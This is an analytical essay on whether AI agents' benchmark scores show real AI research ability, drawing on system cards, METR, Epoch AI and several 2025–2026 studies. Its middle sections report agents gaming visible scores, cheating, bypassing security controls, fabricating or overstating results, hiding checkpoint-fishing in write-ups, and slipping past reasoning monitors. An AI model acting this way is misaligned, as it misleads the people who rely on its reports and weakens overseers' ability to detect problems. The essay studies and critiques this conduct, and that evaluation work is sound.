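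The classifier's results leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success is clear when an agent repairs a broken training run, but usually not when it suggests what to study next. The success rates therefore share some of the benchmarks' bias towards work that is easy to check.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work. All types grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. This fits the view that agents mostly do engineering. The measure is rough, though, because a one-page plan may redirect a whole team while a routine program runs to thousands of lines.

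Some evidence suggests that the engineering help is real. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. But OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the new bottlenecks. This is the reasoning behind Amdahl's law.

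The company says it has already reached its first milestone, an automated research "intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The second, an automated researcher that it hopes to have by March 2028, would also be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and they said that, on average, the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the company estimated that AI had less than doubled the overall pace of progress. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that doubling each person's output wouldn't double the rate of progress, because research gets harder as the easier improvements run out.

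The survey is weak evidence. Redwood Research complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic published almost nothing about how the survey was done, even though it was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much AI was accelerating the company's work. METR, the outside evaluator, suspects that the staff overestimated their productivity gains.

By September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, though it thought its use of recent models had been a key factor in keeping progress at the current rate. The measures lag behind events, and in August the company had reported early signs of a possible acceleration. So far, the way AI researchers work has changed a lot as scores have risen, but it is much less clear that progress has sped up.

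### Ruling research ability out

Companies can use scores in safety decisions without accepting all four premises. They can make the weaker claim that a model with a low score can't do research. Almost any good AI researcher can get a training script to run, so an agent that can't isn't ready to replace one, though an agent that can may not be ready either. Google DeepMind reasoned this way when it used RE-Bench to look for models too weak to speed up AI progress much.

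Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, shows most clearly how the method works and how it stops working. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If it could, the company's safety policy required a written case explaining the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them.

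One of Anthropic's test suites consisted of tasks drawn from research training materials and smaller versions of its researchers' past projects. A model that could do the researchers' job would complete most of these tasks, so Anthropic treated a score below 0.6 as strong evidence that a model could not do it. A higher score meant only that the company had to look more closely.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. It also passed most of the thresholds in a second suite, which tested skills such as speeding up code and training small models. Anthropic concluded that the suites had saturated and could no longer help rule out the ability.

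The newest models no longer get low scores, so the weaker claim, that a low score counts against a model, is no longer useful for assessing them. Saturation also adds little support to the stronger claim, that a high score shows research ability. A pass is good evidence of ability only if models without the ability usually fail. Opus 4.6 could pass most of the tests, but Anthropic found that it still failed many real research and development tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

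Even before saturation, a low score can reflect the limits of the scaffold rather than those of the model. On a task about speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. Evaluators who had tried only the standard scaffold would have wrongly placed the model below that level.

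### What replaced the task suites

Without the suites, Anthropic based its February decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolds and tools.

The first answers were less clear. Eleven people thought a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five optimists, all of whom turned out to have had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Some of the original answers were inconsistent, so it was reasonable to check them. But Anthropic doesn't report questioning the other 11, and rechecking only the optimistic answers could only make the result more pessimistic.

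The staff's comments are more useful than the count. They thought the model had enough raw ability for much of an entry-level researcher's work. But they also thought it struggled to manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities, revise a plan when new information came in, and find simple solutions. The test suites had captured little of these weaknesses. Anthropic called its conclusion more tenuous than the one for any earlier model and, as a precaution, prepared a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work.

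In April, Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores on the old tasks for comparison but stated that the scores had played no part in the decision. This time it surveyed 18 people and asked no follow-up questions. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one within three months. The decision rested on how the official responsible for the safety policy judged the model's performance in daily use. Anthropic admits it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgment, because the model does so well on any task well-defined enough to serve as a formal test.

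The standard had also become much higher. In February, it was whether a model could replace one entry-level researcher. Now it was whether the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Mythos Preview could fall short of the new standard and still have more research ability than Opus 4.6, or even meet the February standard.

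Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, says the company didn't run the old suites for its September release. Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively and didn't think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The model often presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and repeated actions that weren't working.

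The company hasn't given up scores entirely. To check whether AI progress is speeding up, it tracks an index that combines results from many benchmarks, alongside internal measures it mostly keeps secret. METR examined the same model before its release, using 212 benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, an interview and a few tests of its own. It found the model especially strong where success had a clear measure and feedback was plentiful, but below expert level in the tests that required the most judgment. METR tentatively thinks that much of AI research happens with scarcer and more expensive feedback than benchmarks usually provide, which counts against the premise that the tasks cover most of research.

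Anthropic has also built a harder test called *CoBench*, based on problems its engineers have already solved. The model receives the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at some point in the past, and has to find the cause of a problem. A language model then compares the answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

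This makes it possible to rule ability out again, at least for now. But *CoBench* doesn't rank models quite as their users do. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for the same kind of work. Every problem in the test also has a known cause, because somebody had to find the cause before the problem could be included. A model that scored 90% would have shown that it can diagnose faults in Anthropic's systems, but the company would again need other evidence to decide whether it can do research.

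## Whether the score reflects the work

Inferring research ability from a high score assumes that the agent did the work the task called for. Suppose an agent reports that its model predicts taxi fares to within $2 on average. It may have found the true fares in a file it had no permission to open, which is *gaming the score*. It may have tried hundreds of models and picked the one that happened to do best on the trips it used for checking, which is *overfitting*. It may have remembered how the winners of the competition the task came from solved the problem. Or it may never have measured the error and made up the figure.

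### Gaming a visible score

In June 2025, METR reported that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, gamed the score unusually often on RE-Bench. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer's one-week course project, repeated the experiment on one RE-Bench task. o3 gamed the score in all ten runs with the original instruction and in three of ten with a changed one. The other seven looked like genuine attempts. Twenty runs of one task can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that the wording of a task has a large effect.

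RE-Bench is vulnerable to gaming because, in most of its tasks, the agent can run the scoring function at any time. A scoring function checks only what its designers thought to check, so an agent that tries many changes will sometimes find one that raises the score without improving the program. Because the agent can see the score, that change immediately looks like a success. If the score were hidden, the agent would have to guess whether the shortcut had worked. Training may strengthen the tendency to game scores, since developers often reward models for succeeding at automatically scored tasks, and a model that exploits a loophole gets the same reward as one that does the task properly.

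Longer tasks seem to make reward hacking worse. Paper Notes' *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which summarizes a study of tool-using agents, reports that agents exploited loopholes more often when a task chained more steps together. Even models that almost never did this on the standard tasks did it on harder versions.

Newer models still cheat. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. The tests used METR's general suite of software tasks, so they don't give a separate rate for RE-Bench.

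The cheating made it very hard to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time. When METR counted the attempts with cheating as failures, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR reached its estimate of 71 hours by leaving those attempts out, but that left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. None of the three estimates shows how the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on and failed others.

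OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the same model's behaviour in ordinary work. OpenAI took real coding sessions from inside the company, had the model continue them in a simulation, and used a monitor to flag actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate at about one in 400 internal coding tasks. That figure covers more than cheating, since the category also includes deleting data and getting around security controls. OpenAI also says it has seen the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results.

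OpenAI suspects that the behaviour is partly due to the model's greater persistence, and it found that prompts urging the model to keep going can increase it. Many benchmark scaffolds contain such prompts. For example, one scaffold nearly doubled o1's score on PaperBench by removing the option to stop. A scaffold that gets a model to do more work may therefore also lead it to cheat more.

A clean test of gaming would score each piece of work twice, once with the function the agent can see and once with a separate measurement on a machine the agent has never touched. People would then read the trajectories behind the highest scores, where successful gaming is most likely to appear. Closing the known loopholes and rerunning the task also helps. In one study, according to Paper Notes, simple changes of this kind cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% without lowering the agents' task completion rate.

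### Choosing the luckiest attempt

Overfitting can happen even when the scoring function has no loopholes. Suppose an agent trains 20 image classifiers, each of which would label 80% of new images correctly, and checks them on 400 validation images. Some will score above 80% by chance and others below. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or two percentage points. If the classifiers' scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average, and the best of 100 about 85%. On new images, the chosen classifier will still get only 80% right. The extra four or five points come entirely from picking the highest score.

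Chance can also hide real progress. If one of the 20 classifiers were better than the rest, with a true accuracy of 82%, it would get the highest score less than a quarter of the time.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a research agent as repeatedly querying a validation set and using each answer to decide what to try next. Besides picking a model that scored well by luck, such an agent may, over many rounds, tune its model to the particular examples in that set, even without trying to. In principle, its validation error can then be much lower than its error on new data.

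*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025), a study from Meta, compared validation and test scores on 22 MLE-bench competitions. The medal rate of an agent based on AIDE kept rising throughout its 24 hours when judged by validation scores, but levelled off and then fell slightly on the hidden test sets. The agents had often found a medal-winning solution but submitted a different one. Choosing each run's final solution by test score instead of validation score would have raised their medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, a large gain given that the best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts.

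The 9 to 13 points probably overstate what better judgment could recover, because choosing the solution with the highest test score also favors solutions that got lucky on the test set.

In MLE-bench, overfitting inflates an agent's own validation score and lowers its official score by leading it to submit the wrong solution. The official score isn't inflated because it comes from a test set the agent never sees. In a real research project, the validation score may be the only one available.

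*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping group at Meta, questioned whether overfitting was the right diagnosis. In the earlier experiments, agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a weak solution could look strong because its validation examples happened to be easy or because a bug in the evaluation code gave it a perfect score. *AIRA2* instead set aside a tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth to choose the final solution. The agents could not see the answers for either set, and the system scored every candidate in the same way.

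On 30 competitions, the agents' average position on the human leaderboards rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without the fixed, hidden evaluation, it stayed at about the 57th. Choosing the final solution with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with data the search had not used. If the agents had been tuning their solutions to the search data, choosing with the unused data should have worked much better.

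Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation. This fits the case of the 20 classifiers, where the inflation depends on scores varying independently. When every candidate faces the same examples, a hard example lowers all their scores, so much of the luck cancels out. But the new procedure changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the fixed data and how much from ending self-reported scores. The researchers expect that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

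Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, tracks visible and hidden scores separately throughout a run. Agents have 24 hours for each of 29 tasks, such as making a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. They can submit as often as they like and see a validation score each time. Whenever a submission beats the agent's best validation score, the benchmark also scores it on hidden tests but doesn't show the agent the result.

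Because the tasks use different measures, the benchmark converts each raw score into a reward, with 0 for a trivial solution and typically 0.5 for a strong reference solution. Its main measure is the average hidden-test reward over the run, weighted by time:

AUARC = (r₁Δt₁ + r₂Δt₂ + …) / T

AUARC ("area under the AutoResearch curve") is the hidden-test reward of the agent's best submission so far, as chosen by validation score, averaged over the length of the run. In a 24-hour run, an agent that has a reward of 0.4 for the first six hours and 0.6 for the remaining 18 gets 0.55. Early improvements count for more because they last for more of the run.

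The same calculation with validation scores gives a second figure, and the difference between the two shows how much of the visible progress carried over:

relative gap = (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

In this formula, V is the validation average and T is now the hidden-test average. If V is 0.60 and T is 0.54, the gap is 10%. Bespoke Labs warns that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. For example, the hidden tests might be harder. An evaluator could check this by taking a fixed reference solution that nobody had tuned on either set and scoring it on both. If the reference showed the same gap as the agent, the harder tests would explain the agent's gap.

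Much of what agents gain over a long run appears to be real. The average hidden-test reward kept rising through the 24 hours, and models that submitted more often didn't do better (the correlation was −0.26). But in a Claude Fable 5.1 run on the text-generation task, the hidden score sometimes fell when the agent found a submission with a better validation score.

### Remembering a published solution

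A hidden test set doesn't help if the model learned the solution during training. Chan and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4o's MLE-bench results depended on memorization, but their tests couldn't rule out subtler effects, and the finding may not hold for later models. Toledo and colleagues accept that material about the same or similar competitions in the models' training data may have improved their results.

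A model doesn't need to remember much about past solutions to score higher. Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned in earlier attempts at each of its tasks into one sentence and gave it to models as a hint. Across 22 tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.441 in a 200-step session without the hint and 0.547 with it. The hint closed about 70% of the gap between 0.441 and the 0.592 the model reached at the end of its full run. Winners of Kaggle competitions often explain their methods in public posts. A model that retained one good sentence from such a post could gain a similar advantage, and a search for copied code would not detect it.

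The cleanest test is to write new tasks after a model's training data ends and compare its scores on them with its scores on older tasks of equal difficulty. People would have to attempt both sets to confirm that they are equally hard. The new tasks also soon stop being useful for this test, because later models may train on them once they are public. Toledo and colleagues describe a continuous supply of new tasks as an important research challenge. Keeping tasks secret, as TasteVal does, keeps them useful for longer but prevents outsiders from checking them.

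If an agent does well on a competition because it recalls the winning method, its score is poor evidence of how it would do on a problem nobody has solved. Recalling the method isn't dishonest, and good researchers also know the literature.

### Reports of work that never happened

MLE-bench and RE-Bench score the result without relying on the agent's account of how it got there, but in open-ended research that account is a large part of the product. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong et al., 2025) turns the descriptions of workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences into 201 research tasks. Each description gives a topic, such as uncertainty in large AI models, and the agent has to find a question. The agent proposes an idea, develops it into a research plan, runs experiments and writes a paper. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mark each stage, and the benchmark averages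 their scores.

The researchers gave ten of the tasks to Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. Judging by the logs, a common cause was that the code crashed or the agent couldn't get the software it needed to work. The agent often responded by generating plausible numbers and carrying on, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate results.

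The finished papers looked better than the research behind them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet also handled the ideas and the writing, its papers averaged 7.75 out of 10 for clarity but 4.05 for soundness. Human reviewers caught some of the fabrication from the text alone. One noticed that random sampling should have scored close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The LLM judges caught more cases because they could also inspect the code and logs.

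Chen, Xiong and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those of ten people who had reviewed for major conferences. On average, a judge's scores differed from a reviewer's about as much as two reviewers' scores differed from each other. This is modest support, because conference reviewers often disagree, and agreeing with reviewers who miss fabrications doesn't show that a judge is good at finding them. One of the two judges was also the model that had run the experiments, and it gave that work significantly higher marks than the other judge did.

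Ten tasks and a model from early 2025 can't show how often current agents fabricate results, but the behaviour still occurs. The GPT-5.6 system card describes an incident in which the model edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to OpenAI's monitor, the model knew this was false. The expected answer had been written into the script, so the script never computed it.

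The trend may depend on the kind of work. In simulations based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented how much work it had done about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in the coding simulations, where the model works for longer with less supervision, serious misbehaviour of all kinds became more common.

An evaluator could test reports directly by re-running the agent's code and comparing every number in the paper with the output. Another test is to give the agent a task that can't succeed, perhaps because a dataset is missing, and see whether it reports this. OpenAI tests honesty with impossible coding tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol was especially likely to reason about how it would be graded in those tasks and rarely did so in simulations of real use. A model that reports honestly when it suspects a test might not do so in ordinary work.

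### What better checks can repair

Defenders of scored tasks can fairly reply that most of these problems have known remedies, mainly hidden tests, a clean re-run like PaperBench's, and a review of the agent's logs.

| Problem | Hidden test | Clean re-run | Log review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the score | Exposes tricks that work only on the visible score | Exposes results that the submitted code can't produce | Exposes tricks that leave a trace |
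| Overfitting | Exposes it, if the evaluator uses the test sparingly | No help, because the inflated score comes back | Shows how many attempts the agent made |
| Memory of solutions | No help | No help | Little help unless the agent mentions the source |
| False reports | Exposes false claims about performance | Exposes invented results | Exposes claims that contradict the record |

Together, a hidden test and a clean re-run prevent an agent from earning a high score just by inventing numbers or choosing a lucky validation score, so the high MLE-bench scores of 2026 are unlikely to be mainly the result of overfitting or false reports. Memorization and the use of leaked answers are harder to rule out, and some of the leaderboard's entrants have acknowledged using leaked answers.

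Log review is less dependable because it works only if the reviewer recognizes the problem. OpenAI tested how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning alone. On impossible coding tasks and tasks with faulty tools, the monitor caught less misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. In some of the cases it missed, the model's reasoning included a plan to disclose the failure, and only the final answer presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that could also see the final answer would have had a better chance of catching these cases.

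A fall in detected cheating would also be hard to interpret, because a benchmark's logs can't show whether the model cheated less or hid it better. METR considers it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

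These remedies also do less for open-ended research than for the benchmarks. A hidden test requires someone to decide in advance what to measure, and a task from MLR-Bench has no such measure. An evaluator can still re-run the code and read the logs, which would have exposed the invented results in eight of MLR-Bench's ten experiments. But if the agent had run every experiment and compared its new method with an older one that it hadn't tuned, the re-run would give the same numbers and the logs would match the paper. The claim that the new method is better could still be wrong.

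## Whether engineering skill carries over to open research questions

The fourth premise, that an agent good at scored tasks will also be good at open questions, can mean two things. It may mean only that the models with the best scores also do best on open questions, even if all of them do badly. Or it may mean that models matching experts on scored tasks will also match them on open questions. Forecasts that AI will soon take over research depend on the second claim.

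Several studies from 2026 bear on both claims, and they differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. In ResearchGym, the agent gets a goal and a metric and has to invent a method. In the shadow evaluations, it gets a question and has to decide almost everything else.

### A fixed metric and a free method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five papers from leading 2025 conferences and removes the new method from each paper's code. The agent gets the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the paper used for comparison, and must come up with its own method that beats them. In one task, the agent has 12 hours and $10 of model use to find a better way to split materials-science text into tokens. It can run the scoring script at any time.

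An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper and beat the older methods in only one of the 15 attempts. It was typically overconfident in weak ideas and managed its time badly, and its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. But in its one success it also beat the paper's own method for explaining time-series predictions, which had earned a spotlight at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 also succeeded occasionally but failed often.

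One success in 15 is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 32%. Even a low rate can be useful when a metric exists, because a developer can run the agent many times and use a scoring script to pick the best result. An open question has no such metric, so someone would have to read all 15 papers to find the good one.

A good score also doesn't show that the agent had a new idea. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research and development tasks, taking the best of three attempts by each model at each task. Most combined established techniques. Only three (1.2%) contained a novel approach, while 16 (6.3%) exploited a flaw in the evaluation, half of them from GPT-5.5. The three novel solutions didn't come mainly from the highest-scoring models, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

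### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a task closer to discovery. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training a language model that would beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had no internet access and had to run the whole process themselves, from the first idea to the analysis of results.

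Epoch compared the two models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method published in January 2026 that neither model had seen. Standard methods for training on code and mathematics give a model a single score for each attempt, which doesn't identify the part that went wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, many training environments also produce text that explains the failure, such as an error message. SDPO turns that text into a much more detailed training signal without a separate teacher model.

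Epoch's main result is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent achieved:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But its method made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from repeating almost identical training runs until one did well by chance. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out the repeated runs, the share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

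Both models knew that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. It mentioned these runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both models described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms. Neither write-up said anything directly untrue, so a reader would have had to check the experiments to see how little the agents had found.

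By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account didn't mention the method, but the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments.

These later runs are a weaker test of invention because the models had already learned about SDPO, so matching it would have shown only that they could implement a known method. Their failures are still evidence about execution. None of the newer models fully matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

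The test covers a single training method, SDPO, which Epoch chose partly because it had worked. Most research attempts presumably achieve much less than SDPO or the prize-winning papers in *ResearchGym* did. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Unless Epoch had a version without those limits, they may partly explain the model's failure.

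### Good predictions and poor explanations

*EurekaBench* (October 2026) scores agents on the same tasks with both a fixed metric and a less mechanical measure of success. In its 26 tasks, drawn from fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics, the agent runs experiments to find a mechanism that explains some observations. The fixed metric is how accurately the mechanism predicts data, and the other measure is how many of 306 expert-verified scientific insights can be derived from it.

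In one plasma task, two sets of power predictions disagree because differences in turbulence change how temperature and density are distributed. An agent could fit the numbers closely without discovering this. The strongest of seven agents came close to or exceeded human scientists in predictive accuracy but did far worse on insight, and many agents focused on accuracy at the expense of explanation. This is more direct evidence against the premise than a comparison of two benchmarks, because both scores come from the same agents, tasks and data.

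### Follow-up papers for scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent receives a published or nearly published paper with its code and data, and has to write a follow-up. For the benchmark, ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished directions from their own work and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet.

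In some research directions, the agent has to develop a method that beats an existing one. About half of the directions are exploratory, such as one on how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. In those, the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question. The agent sees all the conditions in advance and has no time limit. If it stops early, the evaluators can restart it up to five times.

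An LLM judge then uses three checklists to assess whether the work is trustworthy, with every number traceable to a log; whether the paper, code and records are complete; and whether the findings meet the scientist's conditions for success. A submission is valid only if it passes every item, and none of the 135 submissions did.

| Model | Papers that passed every integrity item (of 15) | Items passed on completeness and success (%) | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions (of 15) |
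|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 44 | 0 |

The zero pass rate exaggerates the failure. In 128 of the submissions, required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate, and a scientist might forgive that in a good paper. No human has attempted these follow-ups, so nobody knows how often a competent researcher would pass every item. But 83 submissions also missed scientific targets the scientists had set.

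The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't completed. The newer models did much better, though GPT-6 Astra also judged the submissions, which may have helped its own.

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the trajectories and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but based it on the faulty schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never run. Fable 5 kept relying on that result in later reviews.

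These results support the first version of the premise. Six of the nine models were also tested on TasteVal, where the best models beat human experts at improving a visible score. Among these six, models that ranked higher on TasteVal also tended to write better follow-up papers (a rank correlation of 0.77). The results count against the second version, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both outperformed TasteVal's experts, but neither wrote a valid follow-up paper.

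### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues fixed even less in advance. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, so the agents couldn't look up or remember the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model for tabular data, such as medical or financial records, becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The alarm has to work without access to the correct answers, and it should ignore harmless changes in the data.

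Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, additional credit for GPUs, and full web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any time, delegate work to other agents, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The goal was a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution, and they marked the finished papers as they would conference submissions.

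| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Neither paper did worst on originality. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and they were impressed by the literature reviews. The agents also repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their expert collaborators before the study, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question underestimated the agents' engineering, expecting them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

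The problems began after the first ideas. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours studying the logs and identified five kinds of failure.

The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. The one working on the alarm tried a handful of signals from inside the model, mostly on data it had altered artificially. When none worked, it concluded that no useful signal of this kind existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim by giving an example.

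The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, observed that the hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

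Neither agent started over when its approach was failing. The alarm agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and settled on a negative result with more than 100 hours left. It could have given the problem to a fresh agent that didn't know about the failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly in Into the Unknown, where it acknowledged that its method had missed the scientist's targets and then wrote the paper.

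The agents managed their time and money badly. The one studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five, and it used just over a third of its model budget. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. NeurIPS allows nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The instructions also told each agent to use its credit for one report from a paid reviewing service, but one agent never did.

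These papers failed because their experiments couldn't support an interesting conclusion, not because of dishonesty. Agents doing delegated work misreported or invented results five times, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft. The agent studying personality traits also ran a fairer comparison with a rival method, which overturned the agent's own main claim. Re-running the code and checking the numbers would therefore have found little wrong with these papers.

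### Objections and a second model

Kirgis and colleagues accept that two papers can't represent AI research, and say that the results may not apply to more incremental questions, which need less creativity. They argue that reading every log in depth shows why the agents failed, which a larger benchmark seldom does. The failures were also consistent across five runs, counting two early trials with the model's reasoning turned off. But the runs cover only two questions, so the consistency could be due to the questions.

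The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, were co-authors of the evaluation, and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released material from the runs so that others can judge. Some of the faults are objective. The paper on personality traits had no figures in its main text and 16 references, whereas the original had 15 figures and 52 references. A blind review would still be useful, since a blind reviewer might have given the paper a 3 instead of a 2.

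The core team's views could also have influenced the study's design and the interpretation of the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan disclose in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them, and they also want opponents on the core team next time. The collaborators still disagree about what went wrong. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents settled on an early belief and couldn't take in evidence against it.

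The most serious objection is that the scaffold may have caused the failures. A fault in OpenClaw crashed the agent's session 14 times in the run on the alarm and five times in the other. The agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues don't think this mattered much, because the two papers were of similar quality. The run with more crashes got the lower mark, but with only two runs, that could easily be chance. A commenter on the essay argued more generally that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

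To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The agent again ran experiments too small to be conclusive, made no novel contribution and returned a badly formatted draft. It did use a dataset with a real change over time, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending most of the $3,000 before it began testing a solution at scale and all of it in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

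The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's fault explains the result. A much better scaffold could still help, since Kirgis and colleagues spent less time adapting Codex. When they asked Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw using the logs of the early trials, it made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main problems. The research agents made much the same mistake.

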